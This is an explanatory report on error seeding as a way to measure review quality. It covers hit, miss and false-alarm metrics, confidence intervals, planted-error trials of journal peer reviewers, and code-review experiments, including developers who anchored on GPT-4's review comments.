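# Planting known errors to measure how many reviewers catch

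## What a planted error can measure

Error seeding measures how well a review works. An investigator places known mistakes in a manuscript, a program, a financial file or an X-ray image, hands the material to reviewers, and counts how many they report. Software developers have long used it to estimate how many bugs remain after testing. Airports use a version of it on luggage screeners, a medical journal has tried it on its referees, and researchers now apply it to AI systems that review scientific papers.

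Planted errors are needed because a signature on a document does not show that anyone checked it. In March 2026 South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national policy on AI for public comment. A month later the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because the reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). A civil rights group cited in *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* counted at least six AI-invented sources among the 67. Malatsi promised consequences for the people responsible for "drafting and quality assurance", so someone was responsible for checking the draft. Yet he told Parliament that his department learned of the problem only after the press reported it (*Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media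 Exposé*). The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, warns more generally that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

Those six references are the errors that came to light. Nobody knows how many others the draft contained, and the same is true of nearly every reviewed document. If a lawyer returns a contract with five corrections, those may be all the errors it had, or it may have had fifty and the lawyer missed nine-tenths of them. The marked-up contract would look the same either way. A contract returned with no corrections may have had no errors, or the lawyer may never have opened it.

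Native errors are mistakes that were already in the material. A reviewer's corrections show how many of these the reviewer caught, but not what share, because the total is unknown. A seeded error, or seed, is a mistake that someone has deliberately placed in the material. The investigator keeps a list of the seeds, so their total is known exactly and the share caught can be calculated.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

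A seed is a hit if the reviewer reports it and a miss otherwise. The detection rate is the share of errors present that the reviewer reports. For seeds, it is the number of hits divided by the number of seeds planted.

Counting how many planted errors reviewers catch requires a rule for what counts as a catch, because a reviewer may reject a faulty document for a reason unrelated to the planted error. For this reason, *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which compares a rule-based checker with language models acting as judges, scores the verdict separately from the detection of the planted error.

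The larger problem is that anyone can reach a detection rate of 100% by flagging every line. Suppose a document has 200 lines, of which 20 contain a planted error and 180 are sound. A reviewer who flags every line catches all 20 planted errors but also raises 180 false alarms, which are reports of errors where there are none. The detection rate alone is not enough to distinguish this poor review from a good one.

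Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Imagine that Anna catches 7 of the 20 seeds and wrongly flags 9 of the 180 sound lines, while Ben catches 14 seeds and wrongly flags 90 sound lines. Ben's detection rate is double Anna's, 70% against 35%. His false-alarm rate, though, is 50% against her 5%. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate gives a rough score on which someone who flags lines at random gets zero: Anna has 0.30 and Ben 0.20. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to raise an alarm, uses a different formula:

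d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Anna's d′ is about 1.26 and Ben's is about 0.52. So on either measure, Anna is better at telling faulty lines from sound ones, and Ben mostly just flags more lines. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same theory to people who oversee AI output.

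Reviewers differ in how readily they raise an alarm. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied 333 airport screeners who checked cabin bags, and found that the alarm rate when no planted threat was on the screen ranged from 0% to 19% across screeners. Ranking those screeners by detection rate would partly rank them by how readily they raise alarms. AI reviewers may show something similar. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The system that caught the most errors (71) made 512 comments, and the one that caught the fewest (30) made 125. It is unknown whether the extra comments were right, because the original papers had errors of their own that nobody had assessed.

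To measure false alarms, a study therefore needs a clean control, a version without seeds that reviewers examine in the same way. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) gave each AI system four copies of every paper, three with seeds and one without. Real papers contain native errors, so a flag on a clean copy may be correct. The study therefore checked each flag, using language models or by running the calculation, and counted as false alarms only those that the check found clearly wrong.

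Published false-alarm rates also have different denominators. Anna's 9 false alarms are 5% of the sound lines but 56% of the 16 flags she raised. Screening studies tend to divide by the number of harmless items, since bags are easy to count. Zubeldia and colleagues divide by the number of flags, which makes sense for a scientific paper because it is hard to count the places where an error could have been but was not. The two rates are not comparable, so a reader who sees a "false-positive rate" of 5% needs to know which one it is.

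### Three designs

The studies in the following sections use three designs. One uses test documents, which are made for the study and whose approval has no real effect. *Keep calm and carry on* describes the best-known example, a trial in which more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, received papers with nine major errors planted in each. With test documents, the investigator can give every reviewer the same seeds and easily add clean controls, and a missed seed harms nobody. However, reviewers may guess that they are being tested and read more carefully than usual, or less carefully because nothing depends on the result.

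Live seeding places the seeds among a reviewer's real work items. In the airport system that Hofer and Schwaninger studied, the X-ray machine projects the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's real bag, about once in every 50 bags in their cabin-baggage study. If the screener responds in time, the machine records a hit. If not, a message on the screen tells the screener about the miss. Unlike a test document, live seeding captures behaviour on an ordinary shift, but someone has to make sure that no seed is later mistaken for the real thing. The on-screen message prevents this in X-ray screening. In a contract or a medical record, a person would have to remove the seed before anyone acted on it.

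Live seeding also makes false alarms hard to count. When a cabin-baggage screener finds a real weapon, the machine logs an alarm with no projected threat, just as it does for a false alarm. Screeners of hold baggage often work out of sight of the passengers, so the machine can show them entire fictional bags. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study, half of these bags were harmless and served as controls during real work.

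Reviewers can also be compared with each other, without seeds. If two people check the same document separately and find mostly the same errors, probably few remain, but if their lists hardly overlap, there are probably many more that neither found. Capture-recapture, a statistical method explained in the section on software inspection, uses this overlap to estimate the total number of errors. It works directly on native errors, but it relies on assumptions about how the reviewers' findings relate to one another.

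### What 7 out of 20 means

Anna caught 7 of 20 seeds, a detection rate of 35%. With so few seeds, luck plays a considerable part. A reviewer whose long-run rate was 25% or 50% could easily have scored 7 as well. A confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates that fit the result reasonably well, and for small counts the Wilson interval is a good choice. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of seeds, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

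[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.35 and n = 20, the centre is 0.374 and the half-width is 0.193, so the interval runs from about 18% to 57%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar interval here, 14% to 56%, but it fails when p is near 0 or 1. If a reviewer catches none of 20 seeds, it gives an interval of zero width, which would imply certainty that the reviewer never catches anything. The Wilson interval in that case runs from 0% to 16%.

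An interval from 18% to 57% includes reviewers who catch one error in five and reviewers who catch more than half, so twenty seeds can show little more than that Anna is far from perfect. If she had caught 70 of 200, the interval would shrink to about 29% to 42%. But a document with 200 planted errors would hardly resemble anything she reviews at work, so the seeds would have to be spread over many documents. The section on airport screeners discusses how many seeds it takes to rank individuals consistently.

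The uncertainty grows when the detection rate is used to estimate the number of native errors. Suppose Anna also reported 14 native errors. If native errors are as easy to find as the seeds, those 14 are 35% of the total, so the total would be 40, with 26 undiscovered. The two ends of the interval give totals of about 25 and 77. It is also a big assumption that native errors are as easy to find as the seeds. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reports that experience in software has shown that choosing seeds is extremely difficult, because it requires a good classification of error types and knowledge of how common and how visible each type is. Its experiment avoided the problem by using spreadsheets with 97 errors their builders had made naturally.

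The formula also assumes that each of the 20 seeds is caught or missed independently, which is doubtful when they are all in one document. If Anna skipped an appendix that contained five of them, she missed all five for the same reason, and the true interval is wider than the formula gives. Zubeldia and colleagues account for this by repeatedly drawing whole papers at random, which keeps errors from the same paper together, and recalculating the detection rate each time.

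Suppose an employer gives one seed to each of 20 reviewers, and 7 of them catch it. The arithmetic is the same, 35% with an interval of 18% to 57%, but the rate describes the group as a whole, not each reviewer. In one office, seven people might read everything closely while thirteen sign without reading. In another, all twenty might read with moderate care and have a 35% chance of catching any given error. Both offices would have an expected score of 7 out of 20, despite having different problems. Giving each person several seeds would distinguish the two offices, because individual scores would cluster near the top and bottom in the first and around 35% in the second.

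An employer who wants to know whether Anna reviews well has to give her many planted errors, and her result is weak evidence about her colleagues. An employer who wants to know whether the approval step as a whole catches errors should test many reviewers, even with only one or two planted errors each. In that case it is better to vary the errors, because if all 20 reviewers get the same one, the result depends heavily on how hard that error is to catch.

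### Why a reviewer misses an error

A reviewer may fail to report a planted error for three reasons. They may not have read the passage. They may have read it without noticing the error. Or they may have noticed the error but not reported it, perhaps because it seemed too small, they doubted their judgement, or they assumed somebody else would fix it. More time might help reviewers who skip passages, and training might help those who don't notice errors, but neither does much for those who notice errors and don't report them.

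Eye-tracking studies in radiology offer some evidence on the different ways readers miss things. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes early work by Kundel and Nodine, who tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest films for lung nodules. In about 30% of the misses, the eyes never settled on the nodule, so the search itself had failed. In another 25%, they rested near it for less than 600 milliseconds, which the researchers took as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, they stayed longer, and the researchers concluded that the radiologist had picked out the nodule and then misjudged it.

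The division between the last two groups is uncertain. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* objects that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single time cut-off may put some misses in the wrong group. The comparison with document review is also loose, since a radiologist who wrongly decides that a nodule is harmless differs from a reviewer who recognises an error but doesn't report it. Still, in most of these misses the radiologist had looked at the right spot, so a reviewer who misses a planted error may have read the page it was on.

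A detection rate combines all three causes, but the choice of seeds can partly separate them. A conspicuous seed is an error that nearly anyone who reads the passage would notice, so a reviewer who reports none of several such seeds either did not read or chose not to speak. Careful readers often miss subtle seeds, so the same inference can't be drawn from those. Tests of whether approvers review AI-drafted work at all depend on this difference. Deletions are a special case because a reviewer could read every word of the paper and still not realise that something was missing. Litvak made some of his errors this way, for example by cutting a sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure.

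Reviewers of a machine-written draft are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers both omission errors, where people overlook a problem because the system failed to detect it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong recommendation. The bias could plausibly work through any of the three causes, since a reviewer who trusts the machine may skim, read without suspicion, or notice something odd and decide that the machine must be right. But a missed seed in an AI-written draft is weak evidence of automation bias, because the same reviewer might have missed it in a colleague's draft. To test for the bias, an investigator would have to give all the reviewers the same text with the same seeds and tell half of them that a person wrote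 it.

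## Flawed manuscripts sent to journal reviewers

Before a scientific journal publishes a paper, the editor usually asks a few researchers in the same field to read the manuscript. These reviewers write their comments as free text and recommend that the journal accept the paper, ask for revisions or reject it. Two experiments in 1998 planted errors in manuscripts to test how well reviewers catch them.

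Baxt and colleagues put 10 major and 13 minor errors in a manuscript and sent it to reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors. Godlee, Gale and Martyn inserted eight errors of method, analysis and interpretation into a real paper that the *BMJ* had accepted but not yet printed. They sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 returned a report. The average reviewer commented on two of the eight errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

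Godlee and her colleagues mainly wanted to know whether reviewers do better when they can't see who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither helped. The group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1 errors caught, a difference that chance could explain. Martyn (2011), in *Peer review*, retells the experiment as an imaginary conversation between a journal editor and Socrates. The editor admits that a few reviewers felt tricked when they learned what the journal had done, and wrote angry letters. He also concedes that hardly anyone is trained to review. Socrates replies that the journal had asked untrained people to do a difficult job and then set out to show that they weren't very good at it.

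### The *BMJ* training trial

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a randomised trial at the *BMJ* that tested whether training helped reviewers catch more errors. The researchers took three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial of a way of organising clinical work, such as how doctors keep medical records. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and locations, and inserted nine major and five minor errors in each paper.

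The researchers assessed 1,256 reviewers, of whom 609 agreed to take part (607 according to the team's later paper). They asked everyone to review the first paper as a baseline. One group then attended a full day of training, a second received a self-teaching package by post, and a control group got nothing. The second paper followed two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after that. Some people dropped out, and *Keep calm and carry on*, cited for this trial in the previous section, reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper.

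In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). The slight rise doesn't show that reviewers in general got better with practice, because two of the three groups had received training by then and the weaker reviewers were more likely to leave. Those who reviewed only the first paper found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who went on to review more.

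Editors rarely rely on one reviewer. If two reviewers each find 29% of the major errors and work independently, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50%, so together they would catch about half. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that all errors are equally hard to find, whereas in practice both reviewers will tend to miss the harder ones.

The averages also hide large differences between reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average) of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of reporting each error, independently of the other errors, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4, or somewhat less if some errors were harder to catch than others. So reviewers did differ in how likely they were to report errors, perhaps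 because some were more skilled, spent longer on the paper or wrote longer reports.

In all three papers, reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other kind of error. A randomised trial uses chance to decide which patients get the treatment, so that the treated and untreated groups are alike at the start. If the allocation is biased, a difference in results may have nothing to do with the treatment. Checking for this is standard in courses on reading trials, which may be why so many reviewers looked for it. They did worse on errors about the study's context. Schroter and colleagues single these out when they warn that editors should not expect reviewers to detect most major errors. A reviewer can check the randomisation by reading the methods section, but judging the context presumably takes some knowledge from outside the paper. The test papers were also outside the reviewers'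 areas of expertise, so this weakness may be smaller when an editor picks a specialist.

### Scoring a free-text review

Counting hits means comparing each review with the list of planted errors. This takes judgement, because reviewers describe errors in their own words and often vaguely. If the planted error is that doctors chose which patients got the treatment, a reviewer who writes "the allocation was not random, so the groups may differ" has clearly caught it. A reviewer who writes "please say more about how patients were assigned" may have seen the problem and put it politely, or may just have wanted a longer methods section. A third writes that the study is "methodologically weak", which is true but would apply to any of the nine errors.

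A strict scorer would count one error as caught here, and a generous scorer would count two or even three. The detection rate depends partly on the scoring rule, so a difference of a few percentage points between two experiments may not reflect a real difference in how many errors reviewers caught if different people scored them.

In the *BMJ* trial, two researchers scored every review independently, and the trial used the average of their counts. Neither knew who had written the review or whether that person had been trained. A scorer who hoped that training worked might otherwise have read a trained reviewer's vague comments more generously. The intraclass correlation between the two scorers was 0.91, meaning that roughly 91% of the variation in scores came from real differences between reviews rather than disagreement between scorers. The correlation was only 0.65 for pairs of editors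 who rated the overall quality of the same reviews. Counting errors against a list therefore appears to be more consistent than grading a review as a whole.

The correlation of 0.91 between scorers is for the total number of errors per review, so two scorers could both count three errors while crediting the reviewer with different ones. This would hardly affect the average number caught but could distort a ranking of which errors are hardest to catch. A high correlation also doesn't rule out generous scoring, because two people who apply the same generous rule will still agree.

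The list of planted errors also leaves out everything else in the review. Schroter and colleagues did not include false alarms as an outcome, and a reviewer gets no credit for finding a real flaw in the original paper.

### What the training changed

On the second paper, the control group found on average 2.13 of the nine major errors, the group with face-to-face training 2.96 and the self-taught group 3.14. Trained reviewers thus found about one more error per paper, which raised the detection rate from 24% to about 34%. For the self-taught group, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.65 to 1.37 errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The trained reviewers still missed about two thirds of the major errors.

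By the third paper the gap had narrowed. The control group found 2.71 errors, the face-to-face group 3.18 and the self-taught group 3.37. These differences were no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for baseline scores and multiple comparisons. The effect may have faded, or the control group may have learned from two rounds of reviewing. It is hard to tell which, because each round used a different paper.

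Training had a clearer effect on what reviewers recommended. All three papers were bad enough to warrant rejection. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the face-to-face group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. On the third, 91% of the self-taught group did, compared with 74% of the control group. Trained reviewers did not generally spend longer on the papers, so extra time doesn't explain their results.

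It is less certain that the trained reviewers noticed more errors. The training covered what *BMJ* editors want from a review as well as how to appraise a trial, so some reviewers may have learned to report problems they would previously have noticed but left out. This is just as useful to an editor, but it would not mean the reviewers had become better at spotting errors.

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, later gathered ten studies of reviewer training, covering 722 reviewers and 491 manuscripts. It similarly concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

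### Welcome results and famous authors

Everyone in the *BMJ* trial reviewed the same version of each paper, but Emerson and colleagues (2010) varied the main finding. They wrote two versions of a report on a randomised trial, one with a positive finding and one showing no difference, planted the same errors in both, and sent them to 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. Reviewers found more of the errors in the no-difference version, according to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE). They also rated the positive version's methods higher, although the methods sections were identical, and were more likely to recommend publishing it.

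Both groups faced the same errors, so the difference can't be due to how hard the errors were. Reviewers seem to have read a paper less critically when it reported success. A detection rate therefore depends on both the reviewer and the document. Testing reviewers only with papers that report disappointing results will produce a higher rate than testing the same reviewers with papers that report success.

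Okike and colleagues (2016) fabricated a manuscript with five subtle errors and attributed it to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. One group of reviewers saw the authors' names and institutions, as is usual, and the other did not. Among the 119 reviewers who completed a report, 87% of those who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not (HealthDay, 2016). Reviewers who saw the names also rated the methods more highly, but the number of errors detected did not differ between the groups.

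Prestige thus changed reviewers' recommendations without measurably changing how many errors they detected. With five subtle errors and about 60 reviewers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference in detection. Still, an editor who counted only the errors reported would have overlooked the famous names' considerable effect on recommendations, so it is safer to record both.

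### Reviewers who stop once they can reject

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care health sciences at Oxford, was one of the reviewers who received the *BMJ* paper with eight errors, and she did not know that it was an experiment. By her account in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she told the editors that the paper had fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable, listed three of the flaws, and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list. The editors never asked for one. She is sure that many other reviewers also decided to "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" and go back to their day job.

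If all three flaws she named were on the list, she scored three out of eight, which is above the average but weak evidence of how many she could have named. Her objection applies to all the experiments that put many serious errors in one manuscript. Schroter and colleagues raise it themselves, noting that some reviewers may have stopped once they found enough to reject a paper.

The reviewers' recommendations allow a partial test of whether scores were low because reviewers stopped early. A reviewer who wants a paper rejected can stop after three fatal flaws, while one who recommends revision has more reason to continue, because the authors need to know what to fix. If stopping were the main reason for low scores, reviewers who did not reject should have reported more errors than those who did, but they reported fewer. Schroter and colleagues found in their 2008 analysis that over 60% of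 the reviewers who rejected a paper identified the biased randomisation. Among those who did not reject, the figure was below 40% for every paper.

So early stopping can't explain the low scores of reviewers who did not recommend rejection. On the first paper, which contained nine major errors, 70% of the reviewers who stayed in the trial and 58% of those who later dropped out recommended rejection, so between 30% and 42% of all the reviewers did not.

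The objection still applies to the majority who rejected the paper, who may have noticed errors they didn't report. Finding more errors makes a reviewer more likely to reject, so this group would have the higher scores even if every member had left out several errors. A reviewer who already dislikes a paper may also search harder for reasons to reject it. If every rejecting reviewer had noticed all nine errors, the average number noticed would be almost seven, not 2.58. That is implausible, particularly as many of them failed to mention the biased randomisation, one of the worst faults a randomised trial can have. But we can't tell from the recommendations alone how far below that figure the true average is.

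Schroter and colleagues reply that early stopping probably affected all three groups equally. If so, the absolute rates are too low, but the comparison between trained and untrained reviewers is still valid, and training would still help reviewers catch about one more error. However, the trained groups recommended rejection more often, which gave them more opportunities to stop early, so the true benefit of training could be somewhat larger than the measured one.

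This problem affects the Okike experiment less because its errors were subtle and most reviewers recommended acceptance, so few of them can have stopped because they already had grounds to reject. An investigator could also ask reviewers to list every fault they see, or show them the planted errors afterwards and ask which ones they had noticed. The second option depends on reviewers remembering accurately and answering honestly, and they may be reluctant to admit that they missed all nine.

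How much the missed flaws matter depends on what the review is for. If the editor only needs to know whether to publish, Greenhalgh's three flaws were enough, and a detection rate of three in eight makes a good review look poor. But authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal, as the editor in Martyn's dialogue admits. If they correct only the three flaws they were told about, the paper they resubmit will still contain the other five.

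### Newer trials

The Okike experiment is the most recent of the five, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated such measurements on human reviewers since 2020. Two recent trials instead tested whether journals get more complete papers if they email reviewers a reminder to check that authors have reported certain items, such as how they randomised patients. Cochrane, drawing on 421 manuscripts, concluded that such reminders probably have little or no effect on completeness. In a follow-up, Ramirez et al. (2025) calculated the share of ten reporting items for which at least one reviewer had asked for clarification.

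With a checklist of this kind, researchers have a known total without planting errors, and the manuscripts are real submissions. But the checklist covers only whether authors reported the required information, so a paper that describes a badly biased randomisation in full could pass.

The 2026 planted-error experiments by Litvak and by Zubeldia and colleagues tested AI systems. For now, the only human results available for comparison come from medical reviewers, who mostly reviewed between 1998 and 2016 and read different papers with different errors.

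## Bugs planted in code given to reviewers

Many software teams have a second developer read each change to a program before it goes into use. The reviewer comments on the change and then approves it or sends it back, as a referee does with a paper. Planted errors suit code well because anyone who doubts that a bug is real can usually run the program and see the wrong result.

### Setting up the experiment

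The investigator needs a program that reviewers have never seen and can read in one sitting. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, used twelve short programs of up to 528 lines, including a stopwatch, a to-do list and a game of noughts and crosses. Two of the researchers and an outside developer first checked the programs for existing problems, and the team then planted 48 issues. They avoided bugs that cause crashes, since a developer would normally notice those before asking for a review. Most of the planted issues, such as duplicated code, made the programs harder to maintain but didn't make them work incorrectly, so running the programs can't show whether these issues are faults.

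Another option is to use native errors recorded when the program was first developed. These errors are realistic, but the list may be incomplete.

Reviewers also have to know what the program is supposed to do. A calculation can be arithmetically correct and still break an insurance rule, and a reviewer who doesn't know the rule is unlikely to catch the bug. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs of this sort and found detection rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the rule was.

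The investigator then sets a time limit or records how long each review takes. A tight limit makes reviewers easier to compare, but the number of bugs they catch then depends partly on how fast they read. In the experiments described below, the investigators recorded the time.

Finally, someone compares the reviewers' comments with the list of known faults. This is easier than scoring a referee's report, because developers usually attach each comment to particular lines. It still takes some judgement, since a comment on the faulty line may only be about a variable's name. Two members of Tufano's team read all 72 reviews separately and disagreed about only three.

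### Reading code and running it

In the early 1980s, Basili and Selby tested whether people find more faults by reading a program or by running it (*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, 1985; published in a journal in 1987). They recruited 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, who averaged ten years of experience.

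The four programs had between 145 and 365 lines and contained 34 known faults in total. In two programs, all the faults dated from the original development. The other two had a mix of original and seeded ones. Everyone worked on three programs and used a different technique for each:

- Code reading meant working out what each small piece of the program does, combining the pieces into a description of the whole, and comparing that with the specification, the document that sets out what the program should do.
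- Functional testers never saw the code. They chose inputs on the basis of the specification, ran the program and checked the results.
- Structural testers chose inputs by studying the code, until every statement had run at least once. Only then did they get the specification, so that they could check the output against it.

On average, participants found half the faults. They found 54% with code reading, about 55% with functional testing and 41% with structural testing. The professionals did best with code reading, finding 16 percentage points more of the faults than their average with the other two techniques. They had expected functional testing, which they mostly used at work, to be the most effective.

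The result depended heavily on the program. The same professionals found about 75% of the faults in a set of list-handling routines, 47% in a text formatter and 28% in a program that maintained a database of references. Seeding doesn't explain the gap between the list routines and the database program, because all the faults in both were original.

When a code reader misses a fault, the investigator can't tell whether the reader looked at the faulty line. Testing can give a little more information. A tester can miss a fault by never choosing an input that triggers it or by overlooking the wrong output, and Basili and Selby could separate the two because they secretly saved the testers' inputs. Those inputs made 68% of the faults visible in the output, and the testers reported 70% of the visible faults, or about 48% of all faults. Better inputs alone would therefore not have been enough to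 catch every fault. One fault was a spelling mistake in an error message. When the message appeared, testers failed to report the mistake nearly three quarters of the time, perhaps because many thought it too trivial to mention.

The professionals also overestimated their own success. After each session, they guessed on average that they had found 75% of the faults, when they had found 50%. Code readers' guesses tracked their results fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79, but functional testers' guesses had no relation to theirs. Asking reviewers how thorough they were is therefore a poor substitute for counting the faults they find.

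The professionals averaged 2.75 hours on each program, probably far more than most developers today would spend on a change of a few hundred lines. A quicker review might not find fewer faults, because people who spent longer did not find more. However, they chose how long to spend, and the slower ones may have needed the extra time to understand the program.

### Security flaws, before and after a hint

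Basili and Selby asked people to look for any difference between a program and its specification. Reviewers at work have a vaguer task and may not think to look for every kind of fault. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested this with security vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. They asked 146 developers to review a code change of about 140 lines online and told them only that the study aimed to improve code review.

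The change contained an ordinary bug and one vulnerability, which was always a failure to check user input properly. For 80 of the developers, the missing check allowed SQL injection, a well-known database attack covered in textbooks. The other 66 got a version that didn't check whether a number was within sensible limits, a flaw with no such well-known attack. In the first review, 65% of the developers given the SQL injection flaw found it, compared with 21% of those given the unchecked number.

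The researchers then revealed that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection flaw, and seven more found the unchecked number. The remaining 60, or 41% of all participants, never found the flaw in their code.

Part of this gain could come from reading the code twice. None of the 70 developers who missed the ordinary bug in the first review reported it in the second, so rereading alone does not seem to have helped much. But by then they were looking for a vulnerability and may have ignored everything else. They also knew from the warning that there was something to find, which a reviewer at work never knows.

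A second experiment avoids both problems. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 developers a 160-line change with two vulnerabilities: an error log that exposed personal data, and an outdated method of protecting passwords. The researchers randomly assigned each developer's instructions. One group of 33 got no special instructions. Another group of 41 was told that the researchers were interested in security issues, but not that the code had any. Each group reviewed the code once.

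| Planted vulnerability | No mention of security | With a warning or instruction |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of the same 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked number (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of the same 66 (32%) |
| Personal data in an error log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated password protection (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

For the error log, the 95% Wilson intervals are about 1% to 15% without the instruction and 32% to 61% with it, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with groups this small. Across both flaws, the detection rate rose from 12% to 54%, a little over four times. Braz and colleagues report that the instructed developers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of finding the flaw divided by the chance of missing it), not of detection rates.

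Two more groups received the same instruction plus a security checklist. One list had 22 questions, and the other had seven, all relevant to this code. Neither checklist made a significant difference. With the shorter list, 46% found the error log and 68% the outdated password protection, compared with 46% and 61% of those who had the instruction alone.

### Ability and attention

Only 3% of the uninstructed developers found the error-log flaw, compared with 46% of those who got the instruction. Chance decided who got it, so the groups should have been about equally able, and roughly 46% of the uninstructed developers probably could have found the flaw too. Most of those probably missed it because they were reading for something else. One developer who missed it admitted checking the code's structure and readability instead of its security.

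The 46% figure is a minimum for the share of developers able to find the flaw, because some of the instructed developers who missed it said they had simply overlooked it. For the outdated password protection, however, the most common reason for a miss, with or without the instruction, was that developers didn't know enough, which an instruction to think about security can't fix.

The 2021 experiment suggests a similar division. After the warning, 81% of developers had found the SQL injection flaw, but only 32% had found the unchecked number. Most evidently knew about SQL injection, though some needed a reminder to look for it. The unchecked number remained hard to find even for people who knew that the code had a vulnerability, and several of them mistook the ordinary bug for it. The warning also helped a few developers who said they had noticed the SQL injection flaw on the first look but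 lacked the confidence to report it.

The developers gave these explanations after the researchers had shown them what they missed, and it is easier to admit "I wasn't looking for it" than "I wouldn't have recognised it". The randomised comparison is better evidence that attention matters because it doesn't depend on the developers' honesty.

A detection rate therefore depends on what reviewers think they are looking for. The 3% would badly understate what these developers can do, and the 46% would overstate how often they catch such a flaw when nobody mentions security.

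Always reminding reviewers about security would probably help them catch security bugs, but it might also lead them to flag more harmless lines. They might also miss more ordinary bugs while concentrating on security. The 2022 experiment couldn't measure that because the researchers had tried to remove every other problem from the code.

The participants were volunteers, and 357 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment did not finish it. Those who did were probably more interested than the average reviewer, so detection rates at work may be lower. On the other hand, nothing depended on their approval, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Planting flaws in code that people will use would remove that difference, but researchers who tried something similar with the Linux operating system caused a dispute, which a later section covers.

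### Reviewing with an AI assistant

An AI-written review also steers reviewers' attention by pointing to specific lines. Tufano's team tested the effect on 29 developers, who had 11 years of programming experience on average, and compared 24 reviews in each of three conditions. In the first, developers worked alone. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT Plus at the time, and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that the researchers had written themselves but presented as machine-generated, and that correctly listed every planted issue.

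Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the planted issues. Those who started from GPT-4's review also ended with 50%, only 8 points above the 42% that the review already contained on average. If they had searched as thoroughly as the developers working alone, and if the issues they found were independent of the ones GPT-4 found, they would have ended with about 1 − (0.58 × 0.50), or 71%. That estimate is optimistic, because humans and GPT-4 probably miss some of the same issues.

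On average, developers kept 7.1 of the 8.8 issues that GPT-4 raised and added fewer than five of their own, while those working without AI raised 7.7. Developers given GPT-4's issues mostly stayed near the lines it had pointed to. Altogether, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 in the condition without AI.

The reviews with GPT-4's help were longer and listed more problems, but the additional issues GPT-4 raised were less severe on average than the planted ones. Two outside developers, rating severity from 1 to 3, gave them averages of 1.6 and 2.2 respectively. A manager who only counted comments would have thought the GPT-4-assisted reviews were better. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the human reviewer has submitted comments. This should keep the human's search independent, although they did not test it.

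The AI review did not save time either. The team recorded over 50 hours of reviewing, more than half an hour per review, and found no significant difference in time between the conditions. Even developers who received the complete list took about as long as those who started without one, apparently because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

Reviewers given the complete list of comments usually kept all of them, and so reported 100% of the planted issues. They might have checked each comment and agreed, or trusted the machine without checking. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because every comment on the list was correct. Adding a few false comments would have shown which reviewers were checking.

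GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably find more than 42%. That would raise the combined detection rate even if the human found no additional bugs. But reviewers would not necessarily search harder for what the AI missed, and they may search less after seeing a long run of good AI reviews.

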